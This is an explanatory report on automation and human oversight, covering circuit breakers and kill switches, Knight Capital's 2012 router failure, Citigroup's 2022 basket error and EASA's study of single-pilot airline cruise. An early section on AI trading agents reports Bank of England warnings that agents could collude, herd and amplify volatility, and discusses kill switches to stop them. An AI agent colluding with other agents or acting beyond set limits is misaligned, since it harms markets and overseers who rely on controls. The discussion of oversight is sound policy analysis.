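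A circuit breaker stops trading long enough for people to decide whether to trade again and at what price, even though they no longer decide individual trades. This helps most when willing buyers have not had time to act, and much less when investors have thought about it and still want to sell. The length of the pause also determines who can use it. Five to 15 minutes is enough for a trader to phone a client or check the news, but a person can do little in five seconds. According to the joint report, the five-second E-mini pause helped partly by letting algorithms "reset their parameters".

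### Guardrails for AI trading agents

Central banks are now considering what the equivalent would be for AI agents that devise and carry out trading strategies. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in a June speech to a European Central Bank forum that agents which respond alike to the same trigger could amplify volatility in a crisis (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She raised the possibility of guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A *kill switch* cuts a system off from the world at once. She presented the idea as a question for research and has not proposed a rule.

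She was more definite about human approval, saying that existing regulation was written without autonomous agents in mind and that relying on a human in the loop for everything they do is "unlikely to be realistic". But she also said at the same forum that a human must be responsible for each model, according to the Hong Kong news service 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026). Her colleague Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had similarly warned in 2024 that heads of trading would be held responsible for what their AI systems did, as Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reported.

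Hall returned to the subject on November 11, 2026, in a talk called "Principals and Agents", listed in the Bank of England's *Speeches*. He warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). The full committee met eight days later. Its minutes, the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), note that actions that are each intended can still produce "destabilising collective outcomes", much as Kirilenko and his co-authors found for fast traders. The committee wants firms' own controls to evolve, including arrangements for "effective human involvement", and says the authorities will need to assess whether system-wide safeguards are adequate.

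The existing circuit breakers would halt a crash started by AI agents, since price moves trigger them no matter who is trading. A kill switch aimed only at agents would need a reliable way to tell which orders came from them. It could also repeat the mistake of 2010, because if agents had become the main buyers, switching them all off would remove most of the buying. An exchange halt wouldn't stop everything agents might do. The committee also worries that consumers' agents could move bank deposits in unison, which could drain a bank without any shares being traded.

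*Project Logos* (2026), a collaboration between the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, is studying whether AI agents would herd. It puts agents built on large language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market and compares their choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules. Researchers can vary the conditions to see what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike, and the project's outline includes testing ways to change their behaviour. The project is still under way and has published no results. In an earlier simulation, *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) found that language models consistently follow the strategy they are given. If so, herding may depend on how similar firms' instructions are as well as on how many firms use the same model.

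A trading halt gives people with different information and views time to decide that the price is wrong. Agents that run the same model on the same news may spend a 15-minute halt reaching the same conclusion again, then sell when the market reopens. A longer halt would help only if it brought in buyers, either people or agents that reason differently.

For now the danger lies mostly in the future. Breeden said in June that trading firms use autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on an October survey of financial firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Among full-survey respondents, 80 percent used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46 percent had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2 percent had given agents broad autonomy. In St. Clair's *Agentic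 traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (2026), traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They have an interest in that forecast, and the NYSE's floor brokers could also have cited the value of human relationships.

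## Knight Capital's 2012 loss and automated checks on orders

A trading halt responds to prices that have already moved, while a *pre-trade risk control* automatically checks each order before it reaches the exchange and rejects it if, for example, it is too large or its price is too far from the market's. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes of faulty trading. Knight's program for sending orders to exchanges had no adequate control of this kind.

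### How 212 orders became 4 million trades

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled SEC order, traces the loss to a fault in a router called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router might send five orders for 200 shares to different exchanges. It had to count the shares it had bought and stop at 1,000.

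Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the share counter earlier in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. The move left Power Peg unable to detect when it had filled a customer's order.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the August 1 start of a new NYSE programme for small investors' orders. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused an old *flag*, a yes-or-no marker on an order that had once switched Power Peg on. A "yes" would now send the order to the NYSE programme on servers with the new code, but would still start Power Peg on any server with the old code. Knight installed the new code in stages from July 27, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

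When the market opened at 9:30 am on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to exchanges no matter how many shares it had already traded. From 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. By the time Knight stopped the router, the firm had bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Knight lost the $460 million on these positions.

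The trades also distorted prices for other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during those 45 minutes and the price moved by more than 10 percent. Some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

### The people who were watching

From about 8:01 am, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that named the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". The missed server had caused this error too, on separate orders for pre-market trading. Staff therefore had time to find the fault, but Knight had not designed the e-mails as alarms, and employees did not generally read them. Nobody acted on them before the open or used them afterwards to work out what was wrong.

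Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building in the "33 Account", which held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million. The monitoring tool, PMON, did not display limits or send alerts, so whoever was watching had to remember the figure. PMON also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate that morning. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where each one had come from.

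The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. New changes often cause failures, so the team understandably guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers, and it began to process their orders too.

The staff struggled to diagnose the fault, which fits Bainbridge's account of supervision. But they could have disconnected the router without understanding the fault, and Knight had given them no guidance on when to do so. Citadel (2013), another large trading firm, argued in a letter to the CFTC that the first five minutes were "really a software problem" and the next 35 were a failure of risk management.

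### The rule that already applied to Knight

Regulators already required automated checks on orders before Knight's 2012 loss. The SEC proposed its Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, in January 2010, before the flash crash, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It adopted the final version that November, and brokers had to comply with most of it by July 2011. Knight was the first firm charged under the rule, as the SEC (2013) noted when it announced a $12 million penalty.

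The rule covers brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. Their controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that exceed suitable price or size limits, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. They must also block orders that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, past a preset credit or capital threshold. With limited exceptions, the broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so it cannot simply rely on customers to check their own orders. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

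These requirements do not include human approval of orders, so a broker can comply without involving people in individual trades.

Knight had controls against erroneous orders, but most of them checked orders before they reached the router, and the error arose inside it. The router's price limit did not apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the open for the opening auction. A limit on the size of each outgoing order would probably not have helped either, since the damage came from the number of trades, which averaged only about 100 shares each.

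Several other checks would have worked:

| Check | What Knight had | When it could have stopped the error |
|---|---|---|
| Second technician reviews the installation | No such requirement | Before August 1 |
| Alarm for "Power Peg disabled" | E-mails that staff did not generally read | From 8:01 am |
| Comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | No adequate check | When the router first exceeded a customer's order |
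| $2 million limit on the 33 Account that blocks new orders | A limit with no automatic block | About one second after trading began |
| Firm-wide capital threshold, for example $100 million | None that blocked orders | About 40 seconds after trading began |

The last two times assume that Knight's positions grew evenly to $6.65 billion over 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second. If losses grew in proportion, the $100 million threshold would have limited them to about $7 million. A $2 million threshold on an account with so many uses might have halted trading on ordinary days, but Knight could have set a much higher one, since even a $500 million threshold would have stopped the router in under four minutes.

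Knight had strong financial reasons to install such a check. The loss pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and within a year its parent company merged with its competitor GETCO. The fine was less than 3 percent of the loss. In the cost model used earlier, Knight bore a large share of *L* and could have reduced it cheaply.

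The firm appears not to have recognised the risk. When its compliance staff assessed the new rule in 2011, they mostly listed existing controls, confirmed that these worked and concluded that Knight complied. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when another of its systems traded using leftover test data. The firm fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate without noticing that, because of a drafting error, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

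One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies when they lost too much money, so the firm knew how to build one. It may have seen less need for one in a router that only carried out customers' orders. This weakens the argument that market forces will lead firms to build good controls, because even a firm that bears the loss will guard only against failures it has thought of. A legal requirement did not solve the problem either, at least before the SEC had enforced it.

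### Who should control a kill switch

Stock exchanges responded quickly. In September 2012 NYSE Euronext, Nasdaq, Bats and Direct Edge said they would be ready to monitor for unusually high trading volumes, possibly to head off stricter legislation, according to Markets Media's *Exchanges Bank on Kill Switches to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares*. Markets Media's *SEC Addresses Market Technology* reported that Lou Pastina, an NYSE executive, described a switch that would halt a broker's trading once its volume passed a preset threshold.

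On October 2 the SEC held a public discussion with exchanges and trading firms. *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by the securities industry trade association SIFMA, reports that everyone on the panel about responding to errors supported kill switches but could not agree on a design. Some worried that the switches would trigger too easily. According to BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren't a "big red easy button"* (2012), TD Ameritrade's chief technology officer, Lou Steinberg, wanted a "human discussion" before trading was cut off in some cases, because an automatic cutoff could destabilise the market.

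A cutoff can do harm when an exchange sees only one side of a firm's trading. Suppose a firm buys $10 million of an index fund on one exchange and starts to sell the same value of the underlying shares on another to hedge the purchase. The second exchange sees only heavy selling and cuts the firm off after it has sold $2 million. If the market then falls 5 percent, the firm loses $400,000 on the $8 million it could not hedge. If exchanges cut off several such firms during a fall, they could also remove buyers from the market, as firms' own shutdowns did in 2010.

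KCG, the company formed by Knight's merger, made a similar argument to the CFTC in 2013. It said that only a trading firm knows its total exposure across markets, so the firm alone should set the thresholds for any kill switch. Automatic limits on the number of messages a firm sends can also prevent it from cancelling orders or hedging. KCG proposed instead that once a firm passes a threshold, its systems should send only orders that reduce its risk, and supervisors should be able to stop trading entirely. It also supported having the firm set an exposure limit and the exchange block new orders beyond it.

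Citadel argued that exchanges should have both the authority and the duty to stop activity that looks erroneous and could do serious damage, because some firms will always have poor controls and one of them can put the whole market at risk. An exchange might first warn the firm automatically, then have staff review the activity, and finally block it and notify other exchanges. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chairman, took a similar view at the roundtable. When a participant called stopping a firm's orders a "commercial" decision, she replied that it also affected confidence in the market.

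KCG's objection is a good reason to design kill switches carefully, but it would have been a poor reason to leave Knight connected. Stopping one broker from trading is less safe than halting a market, because the broker still owns shares whose prices can change. Cutting Knight off after one minute would have left it with roughly $150 million of unwanted positions, far less than the $6.65 billion it accumulated. A switch that allows only risk-reducing orders needs an accurate count of the firm's positions, and Knight's monitoring tool was inaccurate that morning. Schapiro had asked whether a "blunter but simpler" tool might be better, and for this kind of failure it probably would be.

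Some firms installed kill switches without a detailed federal rule. By late 2013, every futures broker that responded to an industry survey had a kill switch or another way to stop orders, according to Markets Media's *Futures Industry Responds to CFTC Concept Release*. KCG was still urging the CFTC then to apply principles like those of the Market Access Rule to futures. The CFTC proposed its own rules for automated trading in 2015, revised them in 2016 and withdrew them in 2020. Critics had said the rules were too prescriptive and could duplicate existing controls. The survey is evidence that firms will adopt some engineered controls for their own reasons, but it covers only the brokers that replied and does not show how well their switches worked.

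### Later rules for exchanges and trading firms

In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI). It requires exchanges, clearing agencies and some large off-exchange trading venues to keep their systems resilient, test them and report serious failures. It does not generally cover brokers' own order routers, such as the one that malfunctioned at Knight.

The European Union wrote more detailed rules for trading firms. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every venue it uses. It also calls for checks before an order goes out, real-time alerts and controls after trading, since each addresses different risks. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, advises that a single decision should be enough to withdraw every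 order, but it also suggests gradual procedures to avoid disrupting the market. A companion standard, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, requires exchanges to have policies on their members' kill switches and on suspending a member's access.

Martins Pereira (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic trading in the new capital markets*, argues that EU rules wrongly leave some simpler execution algorithms unregulated on the assumption that they carry less risk. Knight's failure supports her concern, since its router was carrying out customers' orders rather than devising its own trades. She still praises the EU system overall and proposes only small changes.

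### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On the morning of May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order screen had one field for the dollar value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. At $7,684 a unit, this created 349 orders worth $444 billion, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

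The trader did check the total. But the field that normally showed the value relied on a price from a data feed, and when the feed was unavailable, the system used a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which matched the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them. A separate warning should have shown the value of any basket above $100 million, but it showed only that market data was missing. The missing feed had undermined both the trader's check and the warning behind it, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*.

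A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), from the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, counts 65 of them as *hard blocks*, which a trader cannot override. The rest were *soft blocks*, which the trader could override and did, all at once, without reading the full list. When a final box showed a remaining total of about $196 billion, the trader clicked "OK".

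The hard blocks stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion because each exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares. The other 291 orders got through because these limits applied to each stock separately. As at Knight, checks on individual orders did not limit the total. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the bank had never extended it to the London desk. New York's 2022 limit of $4 billion would have cancelled the whole basket.

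Other automatic features limited the damage. The trading algorithm spread its sales over the day, and further controls suspended 242 orders, worth $163 billion, after they had begun to trade. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes, about 0.3 percent of the mistaken basket. A broad index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4 percent within the first five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

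The trader who made the mistake found it before the staff monitoring trading did. He or she noticed an unexpected figure in a risk report at 9:07 am, found the error and cancelled the orders at 9:10 after several attempts. Because of scheduled leave, the usual monitoring team had handed its duties to another desk eight minutes before the orders went out. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not escalate them. As prices fell, its staff called trading desks and checked newswires to find out why. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team raised the problem by e-mail 20 minutes after the cancellation.

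Staff had also loosened an automatic control that suspended trading in a stock when its price moved too far from its level at the time of the order. They raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 error. Neglect can therefore leave an automated limit weak even when the software enforces it perfectly.

Citigroup added a hard block on the value of a whole basket 11 days after the error, which suggests that the control was not especially difficult to install. Before the error, Citigroup had already seen the need for this control in one office, and the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised its trading controls since 2018. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. According to 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers whose member advised the authority, this was the authority's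 first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

### What the UK regulator found in 2025

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many applied them at an internal gateway, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. Knight had lacked adequate checks at the point where its orders left for the market.

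The weaknesses were mostly in how people managed the controls. Some firms had not clearly assigned responsibility for the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand them well. Some firms tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions. The FCA required two firms to attest that they were making improvements, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

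These findings suggest that automated checks have become normal practice, although the review covered only ten firms and no large banks such as Citigroup. The FCA began with the firms' self-assessments, then requested data and met with the firms to examine specific areas. This follow-up is important because Knight had concluded in its own assessment that it complied with the rule.

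## Airline cockpits: from five crew to two, and the stalled move to one

A trading firm can disconnect a faulty order router, but an airliner in flight has no comparable safe state. Even so, airlines have cut the cockpit crew from as many as five people in the 1950s to two today. Manufacturers and some airlines now want to leave one pilot alone at the controls during cruise, but the plan has stalled in Europe.

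### Three specialists and their replacements

A long-haul airliner of the early 1950s often carried two pilots and three specialists on the flight deck.

| Specialist | Work | Replacement | Mostly gone from new long-haul airliners by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Exchanged Morse code messages with distant ground stations | Voice radio that the pilots used themselves, with a chime when a station called | About 1960 |
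| Navigator | Worked out the aircraft's position from stars and radio signals | Doppler radar, then inertial navigation | Early 1970s |
| Flight engineer | Ran the engines, fuel, electrical and hydraulic systems from a separate panel | Automatic controllers, and screens that show a fault and the steps for dealing with it | Late 1980s |

An inertial navigation system starts from a known position and measures every acceleration. It adds these up to get the aircraft's speed, then adds up the speed to get the distance travelled. Small errors accumulate, so the calculated position typically drifts by a mile or so per hour, which is still accurate enough to cross an ocean.

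The pilots took over the tasks the machine could not do, entering the route and checking that the autopilot followed it. In 1983 a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 left Alaska with its autopilot holding a fixed compass heading instead of the programmed route. The crew flew on for more than five hours without noticing, according to a 1993 investigation by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. The aircraft strayed into Soviet airspace, where a fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. A navigator plotting the position by hand would probably have caught the error.

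### The fight over the third seat

From 1948, US rules required a flight engineer on airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a workload test, so a manufacturer had to show that its proposed crew could do all the work safely. The Douglas DC-9 and the Boeing 737 entered service in the 1960s with cockpits designed for two. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, wanted a third crew member anyway, and United Airlines flew its 737s with three for years.

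The dispute peaked in 1981, when Boeing and Airbus were preparing larger jets that two pilots could fly. ALPA threatened a nationwide shutdown, and President Reagan appointed a three-member task force to settle the dispute. In July, the task force reported that two pilots could safely fly the new jets and that safety did not justify adding a third person. It relied partly on the safety record of two-pilot jets already in service, which was no worse than that of jets with three crew. ALPA accepted the outcome, and Boeing rebuilt the cockpits of 767s it had already fitted with an engineer's station.

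Airlines wanted to save money by flying with smaller crews, but they did so only after manufacturers met a regulator's workload test and an outside panel reviewed the evidence. No one asked stock exchanges for a comparable demonstration before matching engines replaced specialists.

### What the machines and the pilots do on an ordinary flight

Before departure, the pilots enter the route, weight, fuel and forecast winds into the *flight management system*, a computer that works out efficient speeds and altitudes and where to begin the descent. In the air, it tracks the aircraft's position and sends targets to the *autopilot*, which moves the control surfaces to meet them. A separate automatic system adjusts engine thrust.

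A pilot normally flies the takeoff by hand and switches on the autopilot within the first few minutes. When a controller assigns a new heading or altitude, a pilot dials it in and the autopilot follows it. Pilots still make most landings by hand, although the autopilot can land in fog at suitably equipped airports. On a ten-hour flight, pilots may fly by hand for only a few minutes.

The crew therefore spends most of the flight in supervisory control. The *pilot flying* manages the aircraft's path, while the *pilot monitoring* talks to controllers, reads checklists and checks what the other pilot and the automation are doing. The autopilot will follow a wrong number if a pilot enters one, so each pilot is supposed to confirm the other's important entries.

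### Accident rates by generation

Airbus's accident statistics divide jets into four generations. The first, which included the Boeing 707, had roughly three fatal accidents per million flights, and the second had fewer than one. The rate fell to about 0.2 or 0.3 for the third generation, which introduced flight management systems and screens in place of dials. It is about 0.1 for the fourth, in which computers stop the pilot from exceeding safe flight limits.

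The flight engineer disappeared mainly between the second and third generations of jets, so any harm from losing the engineer was smaller than the gains from other changes. The figures cannot show that a smaller crew made flying safer, because over the same decades airlines adopted ground-proximity warnings, better engines, realistic simulators and training that encouraged junior pilots to challenge the captain. Older jets also often spent their last years in service at airlines with less money and weaker oversight.

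### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain left for a scheduled rest, with two co-pilots at the controls. About eight minutes later, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became contradictory, which caused the autopilot and automatic thrust to disconnect. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a *stall*, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift.

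The aircraft was still flying normally and would have kept doing so if the crew had left its pitch and thrust about where they were. Instead, the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it.

The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but the co-pilot kept the nose up for most of the descent, although he needed to lower it. The warning system also misled the crew. At very low speeds the computers rejected the readings as invalid and silenced the warning. When the co-pilot did lower the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, as if he had done the wrong thing.

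The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and never worked out what was happening. The aircraft hit the ocean less than three minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reported in 2012 that neither co-pilot had been trained to hand-fly at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed readings there. Bainbridge had described a similar situation in 1983, in which an operator short of practice takes over when the task is hardest. At least a dozen other crews had kept control after similar failures, so the outcome was not inevitable. The FAA later required airlines to train pilots in full-stall recovery by 2019.

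The accident is a problem for both sides of the argument about crew size. Two pilots were awake and neither corrected the other, which weakens the case that a second pilot adds safety. But a third pilot, returning from his rest, had too little time to understand the problem. The plan for one pilot in cruise has the same weakness, because it would rely on a colleague who might have been asleep.

### The case for one pilot in cruise

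Because duty hours are limited, the longest flights carry a third or fourth pilot so that the crew can take turns resting. Under *extended minimum-crew operations* (eMCO), a flight that now needs three pilots could operate with two. Each would sleep during part of the cruise while the other flew alone, and both would be at the controls for takeoff and landing. *Single-pilot operations*, a more distant idea, would put only one pilot on board.

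According to Aeronaut.media, Airbus has tested the cruise concept on its A350 and argues that it could reduce fatigue and improve efficiency, while staffing costs would also fall. Reuters reported in 2021 that Cathay Pacific was working with Airbus on reduced-crew long-haul flights that could begin as early as 2025. AviTrader reported that Andrea Boiardi, a manager at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), thought only the most advanced aircraft would be suitable, namely the A350 and perhaps Boeing's 787 and 777X.

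Solo segments would save airlines money only if regulators counted sleep during them as rest that allows two pilots to fly for longer. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, found no sign that regulators planned to relax the legal limits on flying time. They assumed the limits would stay as they are, and so expected no economic benefit, only the cost of new equipment, procedures and training.

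European guidance already allows a similar but shorter practice called *controlled rest*, in which one pilot may nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. The solo segments in the new plan would last two hours or more.

### How EASA's researchers tested it

EASA commissioned a study from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The researchers listed what can happen in cruise, from a routine radio call to an engine fire, and asked whether one pilot with a sleeping colleague would handle each event as safely as two pilots on duty. They drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. Airbus, Dassault, Embraer, the airlines' association IATA and pilots' unions took part in consultations (Ferraiuolo, 2025, *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement*). The subject was so sensitive that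 the closing event, planned as public, was restricted to 28 people.

In June 2025 Zon and Roelen concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", not that the plan was unsafe. The manufacturers had to show that their plan was safe enough, but they had not supplied details of the systems they were developing, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work. EASA also notes that the study took the current cockpit design as its reference.

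### What a second pilot provides

Each of the three specialists had a defined job that a machine could do. The second pilot also does jobs like this, but watches the first pilot and can take over from them too. Those two functions are harder to automate.

The "1 percent rule" for pilots' medical fitness shows how much safety depends on that backup. It accepts up to a 1 percent chance per year that an airline pilot will suddenly become incapacitated. A year has roughly 10,000 hours, so this is about one chance in a million per hour. The rule assumes that a tenth of flying time is close to takeoff or landing, when a collapse is most dangerous, and that the other pilot fails to save the aircraft in one such case in a hundred. The risk of a fatal accident per flight hour is then

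10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹

or one in a billion. With no second pilot and no automation able to land the aircraft, every collapse would be fatal, and the risk would be a thousand times higher.

*Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US accident data for 1980 to 1989. Pilots became incapacitated 32 times on charter and similar flights, and 32 people died, all on flights with a single pilot. On scheduled airlines, pilots became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. The charter aircraft had far less automation than a modern airliner, so these figures are weaker evidence about the risk of having one pilot at the controls of an A350 in cruise.

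Under the cruise plan, the autopilot would keep the aircraft level, and the main danger would be a delay in noticing that the pilot was incapacitated. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took an average of a minute and a half to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Zon and Roelen found no device that could match a colleague at detecting all forms of incapacitation. Cameras may struggle with sunglasses or changing light, and pilots are unlikely to accept electrodes. Software that looks for strange inputs would have little data in cruise, when a healthy pilot may touch nothing for long periods. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but they may discover the problem too late, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

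Partial impairment may be much more common than collapse. In the survey, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, about 2,000 times the rate that the 1 percent rule allows for sudden incapacitation. The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include ordinary exhaustion, but exhaustion matters too because the plan would leave a tired pilot alone at the controls.

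### Fatigue, waking up and unchecked mistakes

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia”* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes a simulator study designed to measure *sleep inertia*, the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking. The researchers put crews in an A320 simulator at 6 am, after a 3 am arrival. Half an hour into the session, the first officer went to sleep in the cockpit and the captain flew alone. The solo segment ran its full two and a half hours for some crews, but for others the researchers cut it short after 67 minutes by closing the destination airport, then started an engine fire three minutes later.

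The three crews whose first officer had just woken up dealt with the fire as quickly as the other two. But in one of the three, the first officer did not feel fit to act, and the captain completed the actions alone. The researchers had hoped to test ten crews under both conditions but recruited only five, and each flew only once. An experiment this small could easily have missed a serious effect.

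Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes. Air France 447 crashed less than four and a half minutes after its autopilot disconnected. Zon and Roelen doubt that a newly woken pilot would wait through a fixed recovery period during an emergency, and pilots in the A350 experiment found such a rule unrealistic. After a loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people may remain capable of useful action for only 15 to 30 seconds, and a sleeping pilot would have to wake up and put on a mask within that time.

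Four of the five A320 crews also reported high fatigue during the solo segment, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. The early start was partly responsible, although long-haul crews often fly at such hours. Manufacturers say the plan would give pilots more rest. It might, but this evidence suggests it could also leave a tired pilot alone at the controls while the other rests.

In the clearest example of a missing cross-check, a pilot flying alone during a medical emergency in the A350 experiment chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The error was discovered only after the colleague returned and they reviewed the decision together. Software can check predictable tasks, such as whether a pilot has entered a valid altitude, but Zon and Roelen found no technology or procedure that could replace the second pilot's check on less predictable decisions.

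Toilet breaks are also a practical problem. The lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for a solo segment of two to two and a half hours, and healthy pilots use the toilet about every two hours on average.

Full single-pilot operations would face all these problems without a second pilot to wake. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck point out that if the only pilot collapses, the aircraft must be able to fly, choose an airport and land by itself. Some small aircraft can already do much of this in an emergency. A pilot on the ground could help instead, but giving each flight its own ground pilot would save little labour and add a radio link that could fail or be attacked.

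### What has happened since

EASA had already slowed down before the study ended. In January 2025 it moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). It is now concentrating on a "smart cockpit" that would reduce workload and monitor pilots' alertness. *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (Gilbert) reports that the new technology must first prove its benefits in normal flights with two pilots. This order is sensible because airlines can collect evidence on the technology while the pilot it might replace is still there to catch its mistakes.

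Manufacturers are still pursuing single-pilot operations, and AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* notes that they are already working on the technology that EASA considers missing. EASA is writing separate rules for AI in aviation, and developers demonstrated cockpit decision-support tools at its AI conference in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Such tools could make two-pilot crews safer, and they would also supply some of what a lone pilot would need.

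In 2025, the international federations representing pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) presented the ICAO Assembly with their objections in *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*. It was an information paper, a type that does not ask the Assembly for a decision.

### The unions' case and their interest in it

The federations argue that two pilots sitting side by side catch each other's errors, share the work in an emergency and adapt to situations designers did not foresee. They say new pilots learn much of the job by flying with experienced colleagues, which will matter more as thousands of veterans retire. They also doubt that more naps will solve fatigue, because sleep on board is often poor and many airlines manage rosters badly. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) brought cabin crew, engineers and ground staff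 into the pilots' campaign. Sara Nelson, who chairs its aviation section, called reduced crews "cost-cutting dressed up as progress" in the ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

Pilots' jobs are also at stake, as AVweb points out. ALPA defended the third seat on safety grounds before 1981, and four decades of two-pilot flying suggest it was wrong. The federations also overstate the evidence when they call the risks "beyond tolerable levels", since Zon and Roelen found only that nobody had shown equal safety. But manufacturers and airlines have money at stake too, and EASA's researchers, whose jobs did not depend on the answer, shared the unions' main concerns about incapacitation, fatigue and cross-checking. The unions' interest is a reason to check their claims, but their claims on these three points hold up fairly well.

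Unions helped keep two pilots in the cockpit by making it politically difficult to remove one quietly. Regulators had the legal power to refuse the change and set the standard of proof for its safety. Airlines might have kept two pilots even without unions or regulators, given what a crash costs them, but some were exploring flying with one before anyone had shown it to be safe.

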